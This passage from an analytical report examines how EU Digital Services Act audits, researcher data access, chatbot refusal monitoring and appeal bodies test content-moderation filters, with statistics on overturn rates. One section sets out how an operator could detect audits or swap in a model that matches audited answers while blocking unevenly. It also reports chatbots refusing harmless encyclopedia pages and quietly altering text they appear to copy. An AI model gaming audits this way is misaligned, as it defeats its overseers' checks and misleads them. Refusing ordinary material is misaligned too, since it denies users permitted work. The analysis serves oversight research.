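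The evidence for this pattern is thin, though. The admitted limits come from one firm's report on one platform. The researchers could read only the public versions of the reports, so EY's accuracy figures may be in a confidential annex. A negative conclusion is also a reasonable response to missing evidence. The positive conclusions are harder to explain, and some evidence from outside these four reports supports the worry about them. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on their duty to let influencers declare that a post is commercial. All eight passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and checked it with varying rigour.

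Auditors who rely on a platform's own account of its software also risk being misled. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for recommending 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

### Did later audits improve?

KPMG (2026) compared the opinions that auditors gave on each duty in the first two rounds of audits. By that count, results improved. The share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments. However, 19 of the 21 services whose second audits were out had still received a negative opinion on at least one duty, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

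KPMG is one of the auditors. The three shares add up to 100% in both years, so they appear to leave out every duty on which an auditor declined to give an opinion. That omission matters because of what happened at X.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative opinions on how a platform assessed and reduced the risks it posed to society. One of its criticisms concerned X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had listed the policy only as a way to reduce risk, and FTI thought X should also have assessed the risks the policy created.

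X declined to follow the recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation, and hired a different auditor, BDO, for the second round. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to give no opinion on a duty the Commission is investigating, since the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. BDO followed the advice. Albert objects that withholding an opinion removes the extra scrutiny where it is most needed. It also means a negative opinion can disappear from the statistics even if the platform changes nothing.

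The third round looks better on child protection. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the documents available on 1 December, when some services had not yet published theirs. Most companies now measured their protection of children against guidelines the Commission had issued in July 2025, which gives auditors a standard the platforms didn't write. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected that site's reasons for not checking every visitor's age and rated it non-compliant for the second year running. But anyone can see whether a site checks ages, whereas auditors have to test a feed to establish how it treats a child who has logged in. Better opinion scores do not show that more auditors are running such tests.

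### The fine on X and the Berlin ruling

Researchers who don't want to depend on a paid auditor can use their right under the Act to a platform's publicly accessible data. This data is hard to use without automated access because there can be too many posts to copy by hand.

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act. Of this, €40 million was for obstructing researchers, and the rest concerned advertising transparency and X's verification badges. A committee of the US House of Representatives published a copy of the decision in January 2026, as part of a political dispute over the fine. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, used it to describe how X had handled requests:

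- For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined procedure for assessing requests and granted none.
- It had three employees working on them part-time.
- It sometimes left applicants without an answer for over a month, but expected them to answer its own questions within two weeks.
- It turned away researchers based outside the EU, although the Act only requires that their research concern risks inside it.
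- It steered rejected applicants towards its paid service. Anyone who paid at least $5,000 a month could get the same access that X offered researchers.

The decision also states that X accepted 4.7% of requests in May 2024. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) gives this as the general acceptance rate, but it covers only that month, and most of the other acceptance figures are blacked out in the version the committee published. X's overall rate could be higher or lower. The Commission's case doesn't depend on the rate, because the missing procedure and the illegal grounds for refusal would be breaches however many requests X accepted.

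Fining a platform does not give researchers its data, but a court can order the platform to provide access. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin organisation, wanted to study online debate before the Hungarian elections of 2026. X refused its request, and DRI went to court. DRI had lost an earlier case about the German elections because the judges thought it had waited too long to sue, so this time it set X strict deadlines. A regional court dismissed the claim for lack of jurisdiction. On 17 February 2026, Berlin's Higher Regional Court reversed that decision and ordered X to give DRI access to X's public data until 30 June, with no limit on quantity.

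According to Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, who write from the claimants' side, the court found that researchers have a right to public data which they can enforce themselves, without waiting for the Commission, and that they can sue where they are based. Otherwise they would have to sue in Ireland, where X and most other large platforms have their European headquarters and where litigation is expensive.

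The ruling does not bind other German courts, and it came in urgent proceedings about an approaching election. A researcher studying ten years of health advice, for example, would find it harder to show urgency. In an October 2026 update, Peers still treats it as an open question whether individuals can enforce the Act in court.

### What the data leaves out

Even a researcher with full access to X's public posts would not see the posts that the filter blocked. She could look for posts it should have blocked and study what spreads, but she couldn't measure how often it blocks posts by mistake.

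The software interfaces that platforms provide for researchers also omit much of what users see. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) collects results from several audits. The interfaces omitted about half the content on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. Some left out up to 83% of the contextual information that the platform sends to a user's browser. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became inaccessible within weeks.

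These percentages come from different studies and measure different things, so they don't combine into an overall rate of missing data. The consequences depend on what is missing. If an interface dropped a quarter of videos at random, a researcher could still use the rest to estimate what share of all videos were about dieting. But Stravato Emes reports that coverage is skewed towards English-speaking male creators, and a larger sample won't correct the skew.

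Meta and TikTok also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that the platform later removes. Those posts are often the most valuable ones for studying a filter. Researchers can still count the removals, but they can no longer read the posts to judge whether the platform was right to remove them.

The Act's separate route to non-public data has been fully open since October 2025. Researchers apply through a national regulator, and must belong to a research institution and meet strict conditions on security and independence. In principle, this could give them access to the records that matter most for checking false blocks, including blocked items and their scores. There is little public evidence yet of how well the route works.

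### Paired accounts on TikTok

A behavioural test needs no data from the company. For *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok met its duty not to show minors profiled advertising, which some of the official auditors had barely examined. In December 2025, they created pairs of TikTok accounts run by software. One account in each pair gave its age as 16 or 17 and the other as 20 or 21. Both had the same gender and interest, used internet addresses in Germany and were active at the same time.

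The test ran as follows:

1. For a day, each account searched for videos on its interest, such as fitness, and watched, liked and bookmarked them.
2. For the next ten days, it spent an hour a day on the For You feed. A language model judged whether each video matched the interest. If so, the account watched the whole video, liked it and bookmarked it. If not, the account skipped it.
3. A second model looked at three frames of every video and sorted the advertising into three kinds. Formal advertisements are those that TikTok is paid to show. The other commercial videos come from creators or brands, who either label them as such or don't.
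4. The researchers compared the topics of the advertisements with the account's interest.

A teenager who likes make-up will see some make-up advertisements even without profiling, because there are so many of them. The researchers therefore subtracted a baseline. If 40% of the advertisements on the beauty account were about beauty, against 10% on accounts of the same age with other interests, the profiling effect would be 30 percentage points. (These two figures are invented.)

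They analysed six accounts, which saw 7,095 videos. The counts of formal and other commercial videos together were:

| Interest | Minor's account | Adult's account |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 169 of 651 videos (26%) | 246 of 1,088 (23%) |
| Fitness | 45 of 876 (5%) | 534 of 2,341 (23%) |
| Gaming | 51 of 868 (6%) | 301 of 1,271 (24%) |

The researchers found no sign that TikTok profiled minors for formal advertisements, so on this evidence it obeyed the rule. The other commercial videos closely matched the minors' interests, with a profiling effect five to eight times as strong as the one for formal advertisements to adults. The Act does not forbid this, because its definition of advertising covers only what the platform is paid to promote.

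This study is a good example of what an outside test can do. It cleared TikTok on the narrow legal question and exposed a gap in the law, neither of which an auditor could have done by reading contracts. But the study is small. The minors' accounts received 265 commercial videos in total, 169 of them on the beauty account. The statistical test treats each video as separate evidence, but all the videos on one account come from a single feed that keeps adapting to the same history, so the three pairs of accounts are closer to three observations than to several hundred.

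The main result also has a less sinister explanation. Many beauty videos are commercial, so a feed that learns to show beauty videos to someone who likes them will show her commercial ones too, even if TikTok aimed no advertising at her. The researchers object that the effect on a sixteen-year-old is the same. That is a reasonable argument for changing the law, but it is not evidence of a separate targeting system.

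In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues had sketched a simpler version of this test, in which a platform would be judged to profile minors unless they saw significantly fewer personalised advertisements than adults. With only a few accounts, a real difference can easily fall short of statistical significance, so a platform that obeyed the law could fail the test. The baseline from accounts of the same age avoids this problem.

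### What simulated accounts cannot show

No teenager behaves as consistently as an account that likes and bookmarks every fitness video and instantly skips everything else. This consistency gives the feed an unusually clear signal, so the profiling effect on real people may be weaker. The accounts also used a desktop browser, had no friends on the service and revealed their age only through the date of birth given at registration.

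Simulated accounts can also drift toward content that is hard to classify. The TikTok study began with a fourth pair of accounts, set up to show an interest in politics. Both feeds filled with AI-generated satire and disputes in Pakistani politics, which the software classified badly and the researchers found difficult to label, so they dropped the pair from the analysis.

The main limitation of an account that only watches a feed is that it can't detect false blocks, because it never receives the blocked videos. An auditor can post test items and see which disappear, but she can't reasonably post real threats or images of abuse to test how well the filter catches them. The filter may also treat a new account with no followers more strictly than an established one. If her harmless test post gets no views, she, like any other author, can't tell whether a filter demoted it.

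A regulator can go further because it can demand internal documents. In late 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's feed draws people into repetitive streams of videos on subjects such as isolation and body image. One of its reasons, according to ČT24's Czech television report *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, is that the "not interested" button may fail to change a feed because the software gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they say they want. This bears on whether TikTok's settings work, a question KPMG left unanswered. TikTok has called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, and it can still reply before any final decision.

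Neither test accounts nor platform records show what a feed does to the person watching it. Stravato Emes gives the example of a log in which a user receives a series of body-image videos at 11 p.m. She may have searched for them, or the feed may have kept serving them while she felt worse and worse. Stravato Emes suggests asking volunteers short questions several times a day and comparing their answers with what they saw.

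### Watching chatbots over time

Chatbots are easier to test than feeds in one respect, because an auditor can send the same question to the same model repeatedly without first building up a viewing history. Dai, Lurie and two colleagues used this to build AI Watchman, a public monitoring system described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025).

The researchers chose 421 topics, most of them from the list that the Pew Research Center uses for its opinion surveys, and added 20 that Chinese censors often suppress. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics. Every two weeks, the system asked each model to repeat each page and recorded whether it refused. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which they tested in English and Chinese. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint,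 a separate filter that scores text for violence, sexual content and other categories. Since an encyclopedia page should rarely break a chatbot's rules, most refusals are probably false blocks.

In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but it refused about 31% on the sensitive Chinese topics, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. Violence accounted for 81.5% of what the moderation endpoint flagged, including an account of the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

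The DeepSeek result is solid because the gap is very large and DeepSeek hardly ever changed its answer to the same page between rounds. The difference between the two OpenAI models is more doubtful. GPT-4.1 gave excessive length as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Without those refusals, the refusal rates would be about 1.2% and 1.1%. It would be wrong to exclude them all, since GPT-4.1 called a page on the persecution of Uyghurs both too long and "sensitive", and it repeated more than 380 longer articles. Still, much of the change may be in the models' willingness to copy out long texts, so the headline figures alone are not enough to conclude that OpenAI relaxed its rules on social issues.

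The count also leaves out answers in which a model appears to comply but quietly changes or omits part of the text. Dai and colleagues found this more common in newer models such as GPT-5. A falling refusal rate could therefore mean that a chatbot blocks less, or that its blocking has become harder to notice.

#### A sudden change, or chance?

Regular monitoring can catch changes that a company does not announce. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's soon reached 30%.

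A language model can answer the same request differently each time, and the system asked only once per round, so the number of refusals can change by chance. Suppose a topic has ten pages, and a model that never changes refuses each of them 40% of the time. The number of refusals would rise by at least four between one round and the next in about one of every 19 comparisons. Such jumps would be much rarer for most topics, which get almost no refusals. Still, anyone who picks out the steepest rise among 421 topics should expect some of it to be due to chance.

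Dai and colleagues dealt with this by repeating some of the abortion requests to GPT-4.1 a hundred times each. The model always refused the page "History of abortion" and never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12 times. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in four earlier rounds. If the true refusal rate had been 75% all along, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 256. The abortion finding is therefore fairly strong evidence of a real change, but the Israel finding should be tested with the same repetition before anyone relies on it much.

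Neither finding shows why the change happened. Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication that same week, and Dai and colleagues say the two may be connected but can't confirm it. An engineer may equally have adjusted how the model handles medical instructions in general. ChatGPT users also may not have met the same refusals, because the system tested the models through OpenAI's developer interface and could only approximate the public service.

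### Passing a test and behaving differently afterwards

All these methods work only if a filter treats the auditor like everyone else. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A filter's operator could similarly detect an audit, because simulated accounts tend to be new and to behave with suspicious regularity. AI Watchman's requests begin with the same few words, and its list of Wikipedia pages is public. Other researchers can therefore repeat the test, but an operator could also use the list to lift its chatbot's refusals for those pages only. There is no evidence that OpenAI or DeepSeek did so, and a company that was cheating would be unlikely to have left the abortion refusals in place.

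An operator can also answer the auditor honestly and then replace the filter. Godinot, Trédan and colleagues (2024), in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?*, studied how much an auditor's questions can protect her against this. They assume that:

- the auditor sees only the model's answers;
- the operator may later use any other model of the same general type, as long as it gives the same answers to the questions she asked;
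- she wants to estimate a difference between groups, such as how much more often a filter blocks one group's posts than another's.

Researchers have proved that if models of this type are flexible enough to fit any set of data, no method of choosing questions works better than picking them at random. However cleverly the auditor selects posts, she can't learn anything certain from the answers about the posts she didn't select.

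Suppose a platform has 50,000 posts in each of two dialects. An auditor submits 500 of each, and the filter blocks ten from each sample. Both rates are 2%, so the filter passes. The operator then installs a model that gives the same answers for those 1,000 posts, but blocks all the remaining posts in the second dialect and allows all the remaining posts in the first. The difference across all posts is now 99 percentage points, and repeating the audit with the same sample would not reveal it. The operator could do this without a sophisticated model, by putting a list of 1,000 exceptions in front of the filter.

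People whose posts vanished would notice this extreme case, but they might not notice a difference of five points. Audits are still useful despite this result, because an auditor can avoid its assumptions by sampling decisions that the operator has already recorded. She can also ask real users to share what appears in their feeds, as Mozilla and the news organisation The Markup have done. To deceive thousands of volunteers it could not identify, an operator would have to treat nearly everyone well, which would achieve the auditor's aim.

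A filter can also change during a study without anyone intending to deceive. In autumn 2020, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook users a chronological feed for three months and compared them with users who kept Meta's ranking. The chronological group saw more material from untrustworthy sources, so Meta's ranking seemed to protect users from it. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made temporary emergency changes to its ranking around the presidential election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that these changes reduced the misinformation the comparison group saw. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of Meta's ranking, which readers could easily have mistaken for the ordinary one.

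The researchers had worked with Meta's staff and had far more access than most outsiders get, but the study still had this problem. To interpret such an experiment, a researcher needs a dated record of every important change to the filter, and usually only the operator can provide one.

### Reading X's ranking code

Twitter, now X, published much of the code behind its recommendations in March 2023. In April it added the weights for its main ranking formula. The formula multiplied the probability of each possible reaction to a post by that reaction's weight, then added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report −369.

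An outsider can learn something from this. The company evidently valued replies far above likes, and it let the risk of a report count heavily against a post. But she can't calculate where a particular post will appear. Take one that has a 10% chance of a like from some reader, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report. Using only these three terms, its score is

0.10 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 13.5 − 0.001 × 369 = −0.049.

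If the chance of a report is 0.05% instead, the score becomes 0.136, and the post should rank considerably higher. The probabilities come from a trained model, and Twitter did not release the model or its training data. A post's score can therefore depend on a difference of one report in 2,000 views, which nobody outside the company could check.

Readers of the code found labels the company had not advertised, which identified posts by Elon Musk, Democrats and Republicans. Twitter said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and it removed them from the public code. That may well be true, but outsiders could not prove it by reading the published code, because they could not confirm that Twitter's servers were running the same code.

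In January 2026, X published code for a newer system, built around technology from its Grok chatbot. To verify that system, an outsider would need the exact model in use, a user's full history and the list of posts the system was choosing from at a given moment. X could not let outsiders rerun the whole feed, as they can with Community Notes, without publishing everyone's reading habits. But it could let a user download the inputs and scores behind her own feed, so that she or a researcher she trusts could rerun the ranking and check whether it matched the feed she saw.

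## Do appeals correct the filter or only the single decision?

An author whose post has disappeared knows about a decision that no test account could have found. If she appeals, the operator could use her case to look for the weakness in its filter and correct similar decisions about people who never appealed. Or it could restore her post and leave the filter unchanged. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), she can also take her case to a certified dispute body.

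### The maze experiment

Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, asked whether outside review could stop platforms from removing lawful material just to be safe. A platform that keeps an illegal upload after a complaint may face damages or a fine, while one that removes a lawful upload usually pays nothing. Fiala and Husovec cite a Dutch test from 2004, in which a researcher put a text from 1871 online and sent complaints to ten internet providers in the name of an invented rights holder. Seven providers blocked the text.

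In 2018 and 2019, 148 students at Tilburg University played a game in pairs. One played the provider and the other the creator of some content, although the instructions called them A and B and did not mention the internet. Each started with 10 tokens. The basic game went like this:

1. The provider has 15 seconds to decide whether a maze has a way through. "Yes" means that he takes the content down, and "no" means that he keeps it. Half of the mazes have a way through.
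2. The creator gets 30 seconds with the same maze, because authors know their own work better than a platform does. If the provider takes the content down, she loses 4 tokens.
3. She can pay 2 tokens to object. Three times out of four, nothing comes of it. Otherwise, the provider may reconsider.

A wrong takedown cost the provider almost nothing, but each time he wrongly kept content, his risk of losing all his earnings from that set of five rounds rose by ten percentage points.

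All the students played 15 rounds by these rules. In the next 15, about half of them could also use outside review. A creator whose objection had failed could pay 5 tokens to put the case to a reviewer, a computer program that always ruled correctly. If she won, the provider had to reverse his decision and she received 8 tokens in compensation. If she didn't, she lost the fee. Counting the cost of the objection and the 4 tokens she would recover, a creator ended up 5 tokens ahead if she won and 7 behind if she lost, so complaining made sense only if she was at least 58% sure of winning.

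Without outside review, experienced providers still got 42% of their first decisions wrong, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Nearly three-quarters of their errors were wrong takedowns. Creators learned that objecting was useless and did it less often. In the last 15 rounds, only one objection changed a provider's mind.

With outside review, wrong takedowns and wrong decisions to keep content became about equally common, and more of the final decisions were correct. Fiala and Husovec attribute most of the improvement to the creators' complaints. The providers' first decisions became more accurate only on the easier mazes.

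The first decision in the game corresponds to a filter. Outside review made providers less inclined to take content down when in doubt, which is roughly like raising a filter's threshold. It had much less effect on their ability to tell the two kinds of maze apart. If software operators respond as the students did, appeals might lead them to change the threshold but would not by themselves improve the model.

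Some of the improvement in final decisions was bound to happen, because the reviewer never made a mistake and the provider had to obey. The theory behind the game also predicts that outside review won't help when neither player knows the answer, since a creator who is only 50% sure won't risk the fee. An uncaptioned photograph of Hitler might be such a case.

### What the DSA kept and what it dropped

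The European Commission used this design in its 2020 draft of the DSA, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). The final law differs from the draft in ways that affect the result.

| | Experiment | DSA in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Must the platform obey the ruling? | Yes | No, but it must engage in good faith |
| What does the user pay? | 5 tokens, with compensation if she wins | Nothing |
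| When does the platform pay? | When it loses | Whether it wins or loses |
| How often is the reviewer wrong? | Never | Nobody knows |

Lawmakers made the rulings non-binding because critics feared that binding ones would privatise the courts. They let dispute bodies charge users a small fee, which the platform would refund if the user won. Competition soon removed these fees, because users choose which body hears their case and a body that charges loses customers to one that doesn't. Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, announced a fee of five euros but never collected it. An Italian body dropped its ten-euro fee, and in March 2026 Hungary's regulator cut the Hungarian body's fee from about ten euros to zero. By September 2026, all eleven certified bodies were free to users.

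Sullivan and colleagues argue that a fee structure meant to improve quality now rewards quantity. In the experiment, a creator with a weak case had a reason not to pursue it. In Europe, a user with a hopeless case risks only her time, and the platform pays for the review even if its decision was right. The dispute body gains from handling as many cases as it can.

Sullivan and colleagues, who are close to the companies that pay, base the argument on experience with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership's working group of online platforms. The argument could still be right, and their description of how competition removed the fees is convincing.

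The dispute bodies have not published a direct reply, but they have given their view of the problem before. In the ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), ten of them complain that too few valid disputes get a proper review. Some platforms refuse to take part in disputes over accounts they suspended for "behaviour", even if the behaviour was posting. The network says platforms have excluded thousands of cases this way. Platforms also send refusals that don't mention the post or the rule, and hide information about dispute bodies behind several clicks.

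Eder, Russo and colleagues argue in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that cost still gives platforms a reason to improve, because a platform that makes fewer mistakes should face fewer disputes and so pay less. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so both groups have an interest in the system growing.

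If free access mainly attracted hopeless cases, reviewers would side with the platforms most of the time, so a high success rate for users seems to favour the dispute bodies. But a body that competes for users also has a reason to rule in their favour, so the success rate alone can't show whether their cases had merit. An independent panel could settle much of that question by judging a few hundred of the same cases without knowing how the body had ruled.

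### What the Appeals Centre's figures count

Appeals Centre Europe handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Pinterest and YouTube. When it accepts a case, it asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision, ruling in the user's favour without reviewing the content.

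Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes and accepted about half of them. It reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714, or 59%. It also made 7,378 default decisions. If those count as overturned too, users won 88% of the time, but that figure mostly measures how often platforms failed to send the content.

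The reviewed cases differ a good deal from the rest:

| What the user disputed | Default decisions | Decisions after review | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content the platform left up | About 1,100 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Content the platform removed | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A suspended account | Roughly 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

About three-quarters of the reviews concerned possible missed items. The Centre can often open a post that is still online by following the user's link, but it depends on the platform to show it anything that has been removed. Its 59% figure therefore mainly describes content that platforms left up. The figure also depends heavily on who complained. Hate speech that platforms had left up accounted for 1,433 of the reviewed cases, and three campaign organisations together supplied more than 1,000 reviewed cases.

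The Centre's caseload has since grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026 and an overturn rate of 74% in the cases the Centre could review. The two reporting periods overlap by six months, so their totals can't be added. The Centre counts more than 65,000 disputes since it opened in November 2024.

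The rise from 59% to 74% might mean that platforms made more mistakes, but the mix of cases also changed. From April to September 2026, more eligible disputes were about fraud and scams than about any other subject. In the earlier period, when the Centre reviewed a platform's decision to leave a suspected scam up, it overturned the decision 80% of the time. More scam cases could therefore raise the overall rate even if no platform's filter changed.

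The Centre requested more than 850 items from Google and received two. A creator whose video YouTube deleted therefore had almost no chance of a real review. She might get a default decision, but the Centre would have made it without seeing the video, and the ruling would contain nothing an engineer could use to correct the filter. Meta has become somewhat better at sharing content in account cases, but the Centre says Meta users still often can't get a meaningful result.

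These numbers are far smaller than the number of complaints that platforms handle themselves. Agence Europe's *In Europe DSA has been used past 2 years* cites the European Commission's figure of 165 million contested decisions in two years, of which 30%, or about 50 million, were overturned. Almost all of these reversals must have come from the platforms' internal complaint systems, since dispute bodies have handled only tens of thousands of cases.

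### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

It is tempting to read 74% as the share of a platform's decisions that are wrong, but people don't appeal at random.

Suppose a platform makes 1,000,000 decisions and 2% of them, or 20,000, are wrong. People appeal 5% of the wrong decisions, or 1,000, and 0.05% of the 980,000 right ones, or 490. A reviewer who never makes a mistake will overturn 1,000 of the 1,490 appealed decisions, or 67%, but the platform's error rate is still 2%.

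If e is the share of decisions that are wrong, w the share of wrong decisions that people appeal and r the share of right decisions that they appeal, the overturn rate is

ew / [ew + (1 − e)r].

The overturn rate can move in either direction while the error rate stays the same, and sometimes the worse filter has the lower overturn rate:

| Wrong decisions | Right decisions appealed | Appeals against wrong decisions | Appeals against right decisions | Overturn rate |
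|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.05% | 1,000 | 490 | 67% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 500 | 495 | 50% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 4,900 | 17% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 53% |

People appeal 5% of the wrong decisions in every row. The filter in the last row makes five times as many mistakes as the one in the first, but a reviewer overturns a smaller share of its appealed decisions. Abolishing an appeal fee could also lower the overturn rate without any change to the filter, if it brought in many more people with weak cases.

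The Centre's 74% is consistent with very different error rates. If wrong decisions are a hundred times as likely as right ones to reach the Centre, about 3% of all decisions are wrong. If they are only ten times as likely, about 22% are. Nobody has published the data needed to tell which is closer. A reviewer could avoid the problem by drawing decisions at random. At the error rate in the first row of the table, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 errors, give or take nine.

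Even with a perfect reviewer, 19,000 of the 20,000 wrong decisions still stand if the operator corrects only the cases it loses.

### Rulings that platforms ignore

A ruling can't improve a filter if the platform doesn't apply it to the post in dispute. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 rulings on content from the three campaign organisations and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. In the other cases, the platform rejected the ruling or didn't answer.

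Results vary greatly between companies. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok ended up treating content as User Rights had recommended in close to 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform's original decision and cases in which the platform conceded before a ruling. A stricter measure, which counts only complainants who got what they wanted, gives 69% for TikTok and below 7% for Meta.

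A platform that complies may still do so too late. The ODS Network describes a user who posted about a candidate on 25 November, six days before an election. The platform removed the post the next day and restored it on 3 December, after the vote. It then refused to take part in the dispute because the restriction had expired. The network objects that platforms could avoid outside review by keeping their restrictions short.

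On 13 November 2026, the European Commission published an outside study of the system, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*. It concludes that the mechanism is operational and developing, but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures, better technical connections and cooperation in good faith. It treats implementation as one of five problem areas, along with eligibility, the exchange of case information, fees and how platforms tell users about dispute bodies. This supports the bodies' complaints about missing content and poor information, and the inclusion of fees suggests that Sullivan and colleagues have also identified a real problem.

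The study used documents, legal analysis and consultations with dispute bodies, platforms and regulators. These methods can show where a procedure fails, but finding out whether rulings made a filter more accurate would require judging samples of its decisions from before and after them. The study also doesn't assess whether any platform broke the law.

Hughes, who runs Appeals Centre Europe, thinks non-binding rulings are valuable even when a platform ignores them. In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026), he argues that they push platforms to reconsider and together reveal recurring faults. For example, digiQ, one of the three campaign organisations, brought cases about hate speech in Slovak, and the Centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 84% of those it reviewed. This suggests that filters handle Slovak badly, which an engineer could investigate. The figure is not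 the rate at which filters miss hate speech in Slovak, because digiQ chose which posts to report.

### Content ID's low dispute rate

Copyright filters have a longer record. YouTube introduced Content ID in 2007. A rights holder gives YouTube a copy of a song or film, and software reduces it to a fingerprint, a compact description of its sounds or images that still matches if someone changes the file format. The system compares each upload with the stored fingerprints. If a long enough stretch matches, it makes a claim and applies the option the rights holder chose in advance: blocking the video, earning advertising income from it or collecting viewing figures.

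An uploader who thinks the claim is wrong, perhaps because she has a licence, can contest it:

1. She files a dispute, and the rights holder has 30 days to respond. If he does nothing, the claim lapses.
2. If he rejects the dispute, she can appeal, and he has seven days to respond.
3. If he still objects, he has to send YouTube a formal legal request to remove the video. A valid request gives her a copyright strike, and three strikes within 90 days can cost her the whole channel.
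4. She can answer with a legal counter-notification. To keep the video offline, the rights holder then has to start legal action.

The company that made the copyright claim judges the first two steps. Dispute bodies may not provide an independent judge either. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, does not take copyright cases.

YouTube's first copyright transparency report, published in December 2021, counted about 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of that year. Software made more than 99% of them. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million claims, or 0.5%, and 60% of the disputes ended in their favour. By 2024, claims had grown to about 2.2 billion a year, and uploaders still disputed fewer than 1%.

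YouTube and rights holders can read this as a sign of accuracy. Matching a recording is much easier than recognising a threat, and most people who use someone else's song know it. If uploaders had disputed every wrong claim, the 2.2 million disputes they won in early 2021 would mean an error rate of only 0.3%.

Critics read the same figure as a sign that people give up. An uploader may not understand the procedure, may expect the claimant to reject the dispute or may fear a strike. Fiala and Husovec note that people often contest fewer than 1% of removals, although studies of takedown notices found legal doubts about a much larger share. In two samples of notices sent to Google, for example, 28% and 37% were questionable. Those notices came from rights holders and their agents, not from Content ID, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for YouTube. But they show that a low dispute rate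 is compatible with many mistakes. If uploaders contested only one wrong claim in twenty, 44 million claims, or about 6%, would have been wrong in the first half of 2021.

Uploaders probably leave many claims undisputed because they have little to lose. In that half-year, rights holders chose to earn money from more than 90% of the claims, which usually leaves the video online. Someone who uploaded a wedding video and never expected to make money from it has little reason to dispute the advertisements. A low dispute rate for these claims is therefore weak evidence about videos that Content ID blocked, where uploaders had more to lose.

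The 60% success rate is just as hard to interpret. It can include claims that lapsed because the rights holder didn't answer, much like the default decisions in Dublin. It also leaves out uploaders who were right but gave up when the claimant rejected their dispute.

YouTube's Content ID illustrates the difference between correcting a decision and correcting the filter. In 2018, the Australian musician Sebastian Tomczak reported that his ten-hour recording of white noise had received five copyright claims. Winning all five disputes would clear his video, but the faulty reference files behind the claims would keep causing the same mistake for other people unless YouTube deleted them. YouTube can remove a bad reference file or a rights holder's access to the system, but its dispute figures don't show how often a successful dispute leads to either.

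### What the EU's top court required of upload filters

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for their users' infringing uploads unless, among other things, they make best efforts to keep out works that rights holders have identified. Poland asked the Court of Justice to strike down part of this rule, arguing that platforms could comply only by installing filters that would also block lawful speech.

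In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (case C-401/19), the Court agreed on 26 April 2022 that the biggest platforms would in practice have to use automated filters, and that this limits freedom of expression. The Court's adviser, whose opinion Fiala and Husovec quote, had warned that platforms facing liability may become "overzealous". But the judges upheld the rule because the directive also contains safeguards, which they interpreted strictly:

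- A filter that can't adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones would be incompatible with freedom of expression.
- A platform does not have to block an upload if it would need to make its own independent legal assessment to know that the upload was unlawful.
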